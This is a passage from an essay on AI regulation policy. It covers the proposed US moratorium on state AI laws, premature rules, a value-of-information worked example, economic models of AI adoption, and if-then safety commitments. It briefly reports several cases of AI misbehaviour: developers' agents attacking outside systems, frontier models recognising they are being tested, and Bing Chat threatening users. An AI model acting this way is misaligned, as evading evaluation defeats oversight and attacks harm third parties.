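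### Waiting as a law: the moratorium

Some people who favour waiting have tried to write it into law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, put the idea to a House working group in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium* quotes his earlier outline of a "learning period", which would block new general-purpose AI regulators, licensing schemes and open-ended liability for algorithms, and override confusing state rules.

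In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a moratorium on state and local AI laws. It would have barred states and cities from enforcing, for ten years, laws aimed specifically at AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, according to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025). The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*.

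Supporters argued that the pause would not leave people unprotected. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* claimed that most supposedly new AI harms are familiar legal problems in a new form, which existing law can handle. It also claimed that earlier restraint towards a new technology had led to tremendous growth. Thierer, in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, added that states could still pass rules that apply to all technologies alike. He warned that without the pause companies faced a patchwork of rules, with more than 1,000 AI measures pending across the country.

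The patchwork of state laws may be a real problem, but it is a reason for one national rule and has little to do with waiting for evidence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that when Congress has overridden state laws, it has usually replaced them with a federal rule. The 2025 moratorium would have removed most state AI laws without a federal rule to replace them.

A ten-year moratorium also fits badly with the argument for waiting. Someone who waits for evidence should be ready to act when it arrives, but the moratorium would have bound the states for a decade whatever they learned. Its supporters had no better evidence about AI in 2035 than SB 1047's supporters had about catastrophes. Congress could have repealed the moratorium early, but only by passing another law.

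The idea has continued in narrower forms. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws it considered burdensome and said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that combined a freeze on state rules about AI development with federal duties. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that large frontier developers would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months. The freeze and the duties would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

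This is a much better design for learning, since Congress would gather evidence during the pause and would have to look again at the end. The main objection is to its length. At a debate in December 2026, the Utah state representative Doug Fiefia said that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). METR's November figures give his remark some support. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double ten times in three years and grow about a thousandfold. They may well not keep that pace, but a freeze with a fixed end date makes no allowance for it if they do.

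By late November, the text of the resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that Trahan now wanted state laws to survive if they protected people better than the federal law.

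### Three ways a rule can be premature

A premature rule can go wrong in three ways. It may cover harmless systems or miss dangerous ones. It may become locked in, staying in place after people discover the mistake because companies have built their businesses around it or legislators can't agree on a replacement. Or it may impose costs before it brings benefits, as when companies must comply before anyone knows what compliance involves.

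Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that regulation risks lock-in because it creates categories and may freeze products and ways of working too early. For instance, a law that labels all AI in insurance or hiring "high-risk" would treat a program that rejects applicants the same as one that only reads text from scanned forms. They presented this as a reason for flexible rules, not as an argument against regulation.

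The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society could easily change its course but can't yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, people have built their lives and industries around it, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. A British royal commission in the 1900s thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. Nobody could then have predicted the effects that later mattered most, and by the time people understood them, cities depended on cars.

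People who favour waiting emphasise the first half of this dilemma, how little is known at the start. The second half counts against them, because waiting allows the technology to become entrenched. Collingridge advised decision-makers who can't predict the consequences to prefer choices whose errors they can discover quickly and correct easily, rather than recommending either waiting or bold action. That advice supports a rule with an expiry date and regular measurement over a permanent one, and a short pause over a ten-year one.

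The European Union's AI Act is the clearest test of early drafting. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft regulated AI systems by use, banning a few uses and placing strict duties on others, such as hiring and credit scoring. A general-purpose model has no single use, so it fitted this scheme poorly. National governments had started to discuss general-purpose systems before ChatGPT appeared, but negotiators did much of the work on rules for the underlying models in 2023. The final law gave those models their own chapter, with extra duties for any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

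The Act therefore began with a partly wrong target, but lawmakers corrected it before the law took effect. Starting early may have saved time. The Act became law in August 2024, about 39 months after the Commission proposed it. If the Commission had waited for ChatGPT and the process had taken as long, the Act would not have become law until early 2026.

A more lasting problem was that costs came before benefits. Most duties for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but European standards bodies fell behind in writing the technical standards setting out how companies could comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Companies had spent more than a year preparing for requirements whose details nobody had settled. Lofgren had warned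 of the same defect in SB 1047, and the European experience suggests she was right to worry.

Colorado had similar trouble with a broad AI law, which it passed in 2024, delayed, and replaced in May 2026 before it had taken effect. The new version relies on notices to the public. Broadband Breakfast reported that the privacy group EPIC complained that it dropped important safety and testing requirements. In both places, legislators or officials moved to revise an early rule within about two years, which weakens the premise that such rules are hard to undo. The Colorado case also shows that a revision can remove a rule's protections as well as any mistakes.

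Compute thresholds went out of date even faster. In September 2024, less than three weeks before the veto, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Reasoning models work through many intermediate steps before answering, which they learn to do in an extra stage of trial-and-error training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on many mathematics and coding tests.

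A standard estimate of training compute is six operations for each active weight and each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. The model on which DeepSeek built R1 used 37 billion weights at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The extra training for reasoning added comparatively little compute. Training one of the most capable models of early 2025 therefore took about a third of the compute in the European threshold and about a thirtieth of that in SB 1047. The model fell below both thresholds, although lawmakers had chosen them only a year or so earlier.

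This is good evidence that lawmakers target rules badly when a technology is changing fast. The error does less damage if someone can correct it. The European Commission can adjust its threshold and designate a model that falls below it. SB 1047 was less flexible, because only the legislature could have changed its cost threshold.

### Evidence improves unevenly

The premise that evidence improves with time is partly true. METR's time-horizon series, for example, appeared only after the veto. But researchers learn fastest about whatever is easy to measure. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell give the example of bias in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Developers can easily spot a model that makes openly hostile statements about a group, and train it to stop. The same model may still associate the group with worse jobs or traits, which is harder to detect. A lawmaker who acts only on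 well-documented problems will deal with the hostile statements and neglect these associations.

The researchers' backgrounds can add to the skew. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, cited a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88 percent of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. She also cited an analysis of 100 prominent AI papers, of which only two percent mentioned any negative potential. Funding can influence which questions researchers ask, though it doesn't prove that a result is wrong.

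Evidence is also biased towards harms that have already happened. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell gave the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Challenger had flown safely nine times before, and the whole shuttle fleet 24 times. That record was less reassuring than it seemed, because even if one flight in nine were fatal, there would still be about a 6 percent chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

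Better evidence was available before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight, but the people who decided to launch misread it. The night before, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets warned that cold might prevent rubber rings in the joints from sealing. Their data on earlier flights with damaged rings showed no obvious link to temperature. The commission that investigated the disaster added the flights without damage, and the link became clear. Rings had been damaged on all four flights with a joint temperature of 63°F (17°C) or less, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. Challenger's launch was more than 20°F colder than any before it. Managers had in effect asked the engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe, which they couldn't do with the data they had.

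The Challenger disaster is a strong warning against treating a clean record as proof of safety, and against requiring proof of danger before taking a precaution. It is weaker support for strict AI rules, because the precaution in 1986 was minor. NASA could have waited for a warmer day, while a ban on releasing a frontier model could cost its developer billions and deprive the public of a useful product.

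AI also develops quickly, so the gap between what researchers understand and what companies are using may stay the same or grow, even as evidence about any particular model improves.

### Harm in the meantime

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan made a careful case against strict early rules in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that people will misuse AI, but they ask for a stronger justification when a measure addresses harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens companies that aren't directly responsible for those harms, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. Limits on which models a company may release usually do at least the first two.

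They also doubt that such limits would work for long. Making a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known. They estimated that openly available models were only months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to restrict open models and then approve each new release, and its powers would grow with every advance. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials later removed those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

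Their alternative is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Governments could help hospitals, schools and power companies find weaknesses in their computer systems before attackers do. They could also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, since a would-be bioterrorist needs materials as well as information. These measures would help wherever the danger came from, even if the worst fears about AI proved wrong.

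This is a better position than Casado's, because it doesn't depend on the harm being small. But it does depend on governments doing the work, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments' record so far is poor. They also expect the transition to be rough, and concede that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. Even if a restriction delays access by only a few months, that time may be valuable to a hospital that hasn't yet repaired its systems.

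In summer 2026, developers' own AI agents attacked outside systems. Kapoor and Narayanan object to burdening a company for what a criminal does with its product, but that objection doesn't apply to these attacks. A rule about how developers run their tests would address the cause directly.

Existing law is also limited because courts mostly award damages after an injury, and a company can't pay more than it owns. The prospect of a lawsuit gives a developer good reason to avoid a $50 million accident, but much less reason to reduce the chance of a disaster that would bankrupt the company many times over, since its owners lose no more once the company is bankrupt. Existing law is therefore more adequate for the ordinary harms that Lofgren wanted legislators to address than for those that SB 1047 covered.

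### When a call for evidence is a tactic

Industries have called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes three calls for caution that are hard to tell apart and lets readers guess their sources. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. Another is from a 1990 paper in which the physicist Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. The third is from the letter about SB 1047 that Lofgren and her colleagues sent to Newsom.

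S. J. Green led research at British American Tobacco while the company was playing down the dangers of smoking. He later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". He thought governments should act on what is reasonable in the circumstances.

The resemblance to the tobacco industry proves less than it seems to. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the industry was disputing strong evidence of deaths that were already happening. In 2024 nobody had comparable evidence of mass casualties from AI. Hiscott notes another difference, which is that some leaders of AI companies draw attention to the risks themselves, although she suggests that this may help them gain influence over their own regulation.

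An argument does not become unsound because someone uses it in bad faith. Tobacco companies were wrong because the evidence against them was strong, and a poorly aimed rule is a mistake even if a lobbyist predicted it. Motives matter more when people ask the public to trust their judgment. Anyone can check whether the guidance that SB 1047 relied on existed. Outsiders have a much harder time checking an expert's opinion that the evidence of a risk falls short of a high standard, so they need to know whether the expert stands to gain from that opinion.

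This is why the affiliations of the seventeen academics became an issue. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell pointed out that five of them had business ties that the 2024 paper did not disclose. Joelle Pineau was vice-president of AI research at Meta. Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux had each co-founded at least one company that AI regulation might affect. The paper listed only their universities and research institutes. In October 2024 the group added a note that several members had other affiliations and were giving personal views, but the note didn't name the companies.

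The ties were not secret. Fortune (2024), for example, described Li as the founder of the AI company World Labs. The other twelve academics also signed, and Casper and his co-authors did not accuse them of hiding anything. But a legislator who read only the paper would have seen a purely academic group, and within a week of its publication Newsom chose Li to help design California's next steps. The group should have named the companies. Casado was more open about his interest, and told Fortune that as a venture capitalist "clearly I've got a bias".

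All seventeen academics returned to the subject in a July 2025 *Science* paper with three new co-authors. Bommasani told Stanford HAI that people had used the desire for evidence to obstruct governance (*Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, 2025). The group now focused on how policy could help produce evidence faster, for example by making companies more open about how they reduce risks and by protecting outside researchers who test the companies' models in good faith.

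## When waiting for evidence pays: a worked example

Whether lawmakers should wait for evidence depends on what they might learn, how soon they might learn it, and how much harm happens in the meantime. Economists developed methods for weighing these factors in decisions about land, factories and pollution. These methods can't measure how dangerous AI is, but they do show which beliefs about AI justify waiting.

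### What information is worth

Suppose a government can dam a valley, which would be worth 100, or preserve it. The preserved valley will turn out to be worth either 0 or 180, with equal odds, so on average it is worth 90. A government that has to choose now will build the dam and get 100. If it could first learn what the valley is worth, it would build in one case and preserve in the other, and could expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 180 = 140. The information is therefore worth 40. In general,

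value of information = E[max B] − max E[B]

where B is the benefit of each option and E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the result of learning and then choosing, and the second is the result of choosing on averages alone.

Now suppose the preserved valley could only be worth 0 or 90. The government would build the dam whatever it learned, so the information would be worth nothing to the decision. Information has value for a decision only if at least one possible finding would change that decision.

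Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied this reasoning to irreversible choices in 1974, as did Claude Henry in a separate paper that year. A government that builds the dam can't get the valley back, so waiting keeps both choices open. An analyst who compares only average costs and benefits overlooks this advantage. Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

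Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made the idea famous in business with *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In one example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one item a year forever. The item sells for $200 today, and from next year it will sell for either $300 or $100, with equal odds. At 10 percent interest, a firm that builds now can expect a profit worth $600. A firm that waits a year and builds only if the price rises can expect $773. It gives up a year of sales but avoids losing money on the factory if the price falls.

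Quasi-option value is what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net gain from being able to wait, after subtracting what is lost by not acting now. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two were equivalent, but Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explained how they differ. Because of this difference, learning can be valuable even when waiting for it is a mistake. A politician may be right that more evidence would be useful, but that alone doesn't justify delay.

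### Irreversible rules and irreversible harm

In the valley, only the dam is irreversible. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) points out that regulation is more complicated. Companies can't recover the money they spend complying with a rule that proves unnecessary, which is a reason to wait, but people also can't undo some of the damage that a rule would have prevented, which is a reason to act early. Irreversibility is therefore not an argument for either waiting or acting early until someone shows which loss is larger.

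A small change in the facts can determine whether waiting is better than acting now. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, considered a policy that would cost $2 billion, end a kind of pollution and bring expected benefits of $2.5 billion. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour adopting it at once. But if the government could learn how harmful the pollution was by waiting ten years, waiting would save an expected $1.33 billion in costs and add $1.24 billion in damage, so it would be slightly better. When he assumed that the pollution cleared at 1 percent a year instead of 2 percent, the damage from waiting rose to $1.49 billion, and acting now was better.

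The economist Charles Sims notes that political inflexibility, like sunk costs, can make a policy irreversible, and that this often matters more than whether the damage is irreversible. Much of the case for waiting to regulate AI rests on a similar belief that laws are hard to change once passed. Early revisions to AI laws in the European Union and Colorado weaken that belief.

Whether waiting pays also depends on how fast people learn. In climate policy, waiting can be best if people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but slow learning and fast-approaching tipping points favour early action, according to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026).

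Much of this work treats learning as passive, meaning the truth emerges with time. Learning can also be active, when someone spends money or effort to find out. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies this distinction to companies considering AI, which can adopt it fully, wait, or run a small pilot. Waiting keeps a company's options open but teaches it nothing about how AI would work in its own offices, whereas a pilot provides that knowledge at a limited cost. A reporting rule is like a pilot for lawmakers, because it lets them gather evidence instead of just waiting for it.

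### The example

Suppose AI is either severe, with probability 0.2, or mild. Severe AI does harm of 60 over two periods, 15 of it in the first, and mild AI does none. Strict rules cost 10 whenever lawmakers adopt them and prevent all harm from then on. The numbers are invented, and the units could be billions of dollars.

If lawmakers adopt strict rules now, the cost is 10. If they never regulate, the expected cost is 0.2 × 60 = 12. If they have no prospect of learning anything by waiting, they should act now.

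If they wait, they accept an expected harm of 0.2 × 15 = 3 in the first period. What happens next depends on whether they have learned the truth by the start of the second:

- **They know the truth.** They adopt strict rules only if AI is severe, at an expected cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2.
- **They still don't know.** Strict rules would cost 10, while the remaining harm of 45 has an expected cost of 0.2 × 45 = 9. They leave AI unregulated and expect to lose 9.

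Knowing the truth therefore saves 9 − 2 = 7. Under plain waiting, where lawmakers do nothing to speed up learning, they have a 0.2 chance of knowing it in time:

3 + (0.2 × 2) + (0.8 × 9) = 10.6

A reporting rule costs 0.5 and raises that chance to 0.8:

3 + 0.5 + (0.8 × 2) + (0.2 × 9) = 6.9

Plain waiting is slightly worse than adopting strict rules now, and waiting with reporting is much better than either. The information lawmakers can expect from plain waiting is worth 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, less than the 2 they lose by delaying the rules. This illustrates Traeger's distinction, since the information has value but waiting for it is still a mistake. With reporting, the expected information is worth 0.8 × 7 = 5.6.

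With these numbers, people who opposed strict rules in 2024 were right that waiting could be better, but only if lawmakers required reporting in the meantime. A veto that blocks both the strict rules and the reporting requirement leads to the worst of the three results.

### Changing the numbers

| Case | Strict rules now | Plain waiting | Waiting with reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | **10** | 10.6 | **6.9** |
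| 40 of the 60 falls in period one | **10** | 11.6 | 10.9 |
| Probability of severe AI is 0.02 | 10 | **1.06** | 1.14 |

In the second case, most of the harm comes early. Lawmakers who wait accept an expected harm of 0.2 × 40 = 8 in the first period. The remaining harm is only 20, so if they still don't know the truth, the expected harm from then on is 0.2 × 20 = 4.

- Plain waiting: 8 + (0.2 × 2) + (0.8 × 4) = 11.6
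- Waiting with reporting: 8 + 0.5 + (0.8 × 2) + (0.2 × 4) = 10.9

In this case, strict rules now are the best choice because the evidence arrives after most of the damage. People who expect a sudden leap in AI's abilities have something like this in mind. The total harm and its probability are the same as before, so anyone who wants strict rules now has to show that the harm will be both large and early.

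In the third case, severe AI is ten times less likely. The expected harm in the first period is 0.3. Lawmakers' expected loss is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 if they know the truth and 0.02 × 45 = 0.9 if they don't.

- Plain waiting: 0.3 + (0.2 × 0.2) + (0.8 × 0.9) = 1.06
- Waiting with reporting: 0.3 + 0.5 + (0.8 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.9) = 1.14

Knowing the truth now saves only 0.7. The reporting rule raises the chance of knowing it by 0.6, so the rule is worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which is less than its cost of 0.5. Someone who is confident that severe AI is this unlikely can therefore consistently oppose even a reporting rule.

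One mistake is much worse than the other, however. Requiring reporting wastes 0.08 if the probability is really 2 percent, while leaving it out loses 3.7 if the probability is really 20 percent. A lawmaker who can't tell which estimate is right should therefore require reporting. With the original costs and timing, waiting while requiring reporting is the best choice at any probability from about 2.4 to 33 percent, so people who disagree widely about the danger could still agree on that choice.

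A cheaper reporting rule would widen that range. If it cost 0.05 and worked as well, it would be worth having at any probability above about 0.24 percent. A more expensive rule would narrow the range, so answering the objection that reporting rules can waste effort requires figures for what they cost and what they reveal.

Uncertainty alone doesn't favour precaution. Suppose severe AI is half as likely but twice as harmful, with a probability of 0.1 and harm of 120, of which 30 comes in the first period. The expected harm is still 12, but the cost of waiting with reporting falls from 6.9 to 6.1, because lawmakers are more likely to discover that they don't need strict rules. Pindyck found the same effect in his pollution example and called it a "good news principle", in which the value of waiting comes from the chance of avoiding a rule that would have proved unnecessary.

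Strict rules become more attractive if lawmakers can undo them. Suppose they adopt strict rules and reporting together, and can recover 60 percent of the cost of the rules by repealing them. The chance that AI is mild and they find out is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the expected cost is 10.5 − (0.64 × 6) ≈ 6.7, slightly less than that of waiting with reporting. An expiry date might make repeal easier, but it would do little for a company that had already spent the money or abandoned a product.

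### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the harm in the first period doesn't reveal that AI is severe. That is plausible if the harm is hard to trace or builds up before anyone notices. If lawmakers would recognise the harm, plain waiting becomes less harmful, but some of their evidence would then be injuries that strict rules would have prevented.

The example also assumes that strict rules prevent all the harm, but companies might move elsewhere, or the rules might target the wrong models. If the rules stopped only half the harm, adopting them now would have an expected cost of 10 + (0.2 × 30) = 16, more than the 12 expected from doing nothing. In the example, the reporting rule only provides information. In practice, it might prevent some harm, because a company that has to disclose a danger has more reason to fix it, or it might do damage by giving false reassurance.

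The example assumes that developers don't react to anything, but real developers compete. Companies facing a large, uncertain and irreversible investment normally have a reason to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which that reason can disappear. If a catastrophe would hurt every company equally whoever caused it, the harm cancels out when each company compares moving first with moving second, so it doesn't affect when they deploy. Lawmakers who wait therefore can't count on developers to wait with them, and the harm may come earlier than they assumed.

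Finally, the example adds up gains and losses but leaves out who bears them. The cost of strict rules would fall first on developers and their customers, while the harm could fall on anyone. Someone who thinks people have a right not to be exposed to a catastrophe without their consent may reject the calculation even if the numbers are right.

### Economic models of AI regulation

Economists have built fuller models of how fast society should adopt AI while still learning about its dangers. Their conclusions differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

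*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models AI spreading through the economy sector by sector, with some chance of a disaster that reveals it to be harmful. After a disaster, some sectors that already use AI can't stop using it. In the paper's illustration, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster will eventually happen. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using AI by then can't stop. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, and by the paper's formula the 20 percent falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without one.

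The best policy in this illustration is to start slowly and speed up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if AI raises annual growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points. Adoption is slower in the second case partly because of the assumption that more capable AI does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of AI's benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses comparatively little. Companies left to themselves adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

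Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn only as time passes, at a speed that doesn't depend on how widely they use AI. They acknowledge that early use might speed up learning, and that the model's key quantities are hugely uncertain. *Dark Speculation* (2025) objects that a regulator using the model would need some estimate of the damage in advance, because the model doesn't cover learning about its size. Acemoglu and Lensman's 40 to 60 years are therefore best read as an illustration of how slow passive learning can be.

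Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changed the assumption about learning and often got the opposite answer. In his main model, people discover harm only by using AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 30 percent chance of also doing damage of 4 in each. Using it fully in the first period has an expected result of 1 − (0.3 × 4) = −0.2, so a regulator who considered only that period would refuse. But full use also reveals whether AI is harmful. If it is, people stop using it, and if it is harmless, which has a 70 percent chance, they gain another 1 in the second period. Ignoring discounting, the expected total is −0.2 + 0.7 = 0.5, so the regulator should allow it.

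That argument depends on people being able to stop using AI. When they can't, Gans found that a regulator inclined to allow AI should become more cautious, while one inclined to refuse may still want to allow a little in order to learn. He also found that if researchers can discover harm without public use, which he called "lab learning", there is no reason to speed up adoption to learn, and an optimistic regulator should slow it down if it is irreversible.

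Gans was writing mainly about harms such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. Lab tests can miss harms that depend on how millions of people respond to a product, so learning by use has advantages for those harms. But it is a very poor way to learn whether AI can help someone build a biological weapon. Gans thought better lab learning was a promising aim for policy because it might be the cheapest way to learn. A rule requiring developers to test and report is meant to improve lab learning.

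In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combined both kinds of learning. In their model, the regulator doesn't know what the developer has learned, and the developer may care too little about harm to others. They proved that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. This limit caps how far the developer may scale up the technology in each period, and the regulator adjusts it as it learns. It is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never later have reason to replace. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), proposed taxing research up to a hard limit, which the regulator can raise if learning more is worth the risk or lower if it becomes more worried.

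With a speed limit, the regulator is guaranteed to do at least as well as if it controlled the technology directly using the information it has. The strength of that guarantee depends on how much the regulator knows, so a reporting rule could improve the speed limit by giving the regulator better evidence for setting it. The mathematics doesn't show how to measure a frontier model's scale or how to enforce a limit, and the weaknesses of compute thresholds suggest that measurement alone would be hard.

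In a newer model, from Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the main unknown is how much protection safety research provides. A regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI without delaying development so long that a rival catches up. Gan studied a plan in which a lab first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path. The lab can keep to that path because its computing power has grown in the meantime, so the same research takes a smaller share of it.

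In Gan's main scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. One version of the plan cuts this risk to 8 percent even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, but customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. If the regulator knew that safety research was as productive as the scenario's central estimate, it could choose a version in which customers lose only 4.1 percent. Better evidence about safety research could therefore spare them most of this loss. The risk figures come from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and Gan represents the rival only as a fixed deadline, so the result shows what information might be worth but doesn't establish how dangerous AI is.

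### Deciding in advance what a finding would change

The reporting rule in the worked example is worth its cost because lawmakers act on what they learn. If strict rules instead cost 50, even lawmakers who knew that AI was severe would prefer to accept the remaining harm of 45, so no report could change their decision and the 0.5 spent on reporting would be wasted. It would also be wasted if lawmakers had promised to vote against strict rules whatever the reports contained.

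This is a practical problem for trajectory evidence. For example, no law depends on whether Claude leads 20, 40 or 60 percent of Anthropic's research. A legislator who wants such numbers should be able to name a value that would change their vote.

One way to deal with this is to use if-then commitments, which fix the response before the evidence arrives. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, set out the idea in 2024. In one of his examples, described by Transformer, the trigger is a model that can stand in for an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons. The response is safeguards that would reliably stop a determined person from getting that advice, and security that would make it very hard for terrorists to steal the model. Until a model reaches the trigger, developers only have to plan and keep testing, so people who disagree about whether AI will ever be that dangerous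 can accept the same commitment.

Such a commitment also avoids the delay of passing a law. The worked example assumed that lawmakers could adopt strict rules as soon as they learned that the harm from AI was severe. Transformer suggested that legislation might take another 24 months. If another 15 of the harm occurred during that delay, the cost of waiting with reporting would rise from 6.9 to 9.3, and waiting would lose most of its advantage over adopting strict rules now. Rules enacted in advance, to take effect once severe harm was found, would avoid the extra 2.4.

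Developers have written their own versions. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to publish policies of this kind. The policies list dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, and describe the protections a model needs once it has them.

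A trigger is only as reliable as the test behind it. Suppose that when AI is severe, the reports in the worked example wrongly indicate half the time that it is mild. The cost of waiting with reporting then rises from 6.9 to 9.7, barely below the cost of strict rules now. Tests of frontier models can go wrong in this way because the models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. A test can also be too imprecise to show whether a model has passed the trigger, as the wide ranges around METR's time-horizon estimates suggest.

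The commitment therefore has to specify what happens when a test is inconclusive. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold for help with weapons, so it applied the stronger protections as a precaution. If lawmakers in the worked example adopted strict rules whenever the truth was still unknown, they would raise the cost of waiting with reporting only from 6.9 to 7.1, and they would remove a developer's incentive to leave the question open.

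The other main objection is that a company can abandon a voluntary commitment when it becomes expensive. Transformer cited reports of rushed safety testing at OpenAI as a sign that companies will ignore their promises under competitive pressure. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported in November that critics still held this decision against the company when they signed a statement calling it unsafe.

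A company can have a good reason for such a change, since a pause by one developer may achieve little if the others carry on. But the commitment was meant to settle the response before anyone had a strong interest in avoiding it, and the change defeats that purpose. If the promise holds only while rivals keep theirs, it is weakest during a race, when the public needs it most.

Governments could set the triggers themselves for every developer, but Transformer argued that it was too early to put particular triggers into law because nobody yet knew enough about which abilities to test for or how to test for them. It preferred the approach of SB 1047, which would have held each company to its own safety plan. That approach makes it harder for a company to break its commitments, but the company can still set its thresholds high or choose a test its models will pass. A government needs to see the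 test results to enforce either kind of trigger. Otherwise, the company alone will decide whether its model has reached the threshold.

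## The argument for regulating to obtain evidence

Lawmakers who want to act on evidence about AI need a way to get it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argued that getting it should be the first goal of regulation. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI policy should rest on evidence.
2. The existing evidence about AI's risks is scarce and biased.
3. Companies won't supply the missing evidence unless someone requires it.
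4. Process regulation can obtain it at low cost.
5. Therefore, a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt such rules now.

Both sides accept that policy should rest on evidence. People who demand strong evidence before a ban have little reason to object to collecting it, so to reject the argument they have to dispute one of its other premises.

Evidence about AI is biased towards harms that are easy to measure or have already happened, and safety tests can measure something other than safety. Casper and his co-authors cited Ren and colleagues (2024), who found that many tests of whether a model is harmless mostly reflected how capable it was. A developer could report better scores on such a test every year just because its models were becoming more capable.

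Microsoft's handling of Bing Chat, a chatbot it announced in February 2023, is an example of how companies keep evidence to themselves. Users found that the chatbot sometimes turned hostile and threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind it, although other developers could have learned from one. Outside testers can't fully make up for this silence. The essay *Total research transparency would be nice* complains that evaluators such as METR have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish about a company.

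OpenAI and Anthropic have published internal measurements that no law required, so companies do sometimes supply evidence unprompted. But the argument requires only that companies won't reliably publish evidence that hurts them.

The argument also depends on the new evidence being better than the old. If evidence is biased because companies choose what to measure, a law that makes them publish whatever they have measured will preserve the bias. The argument is therefore stronger for rules that specify some of the measurements, or let outsiders make them, than for rules that only require companies to publish.

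### Process rules and substantive rules

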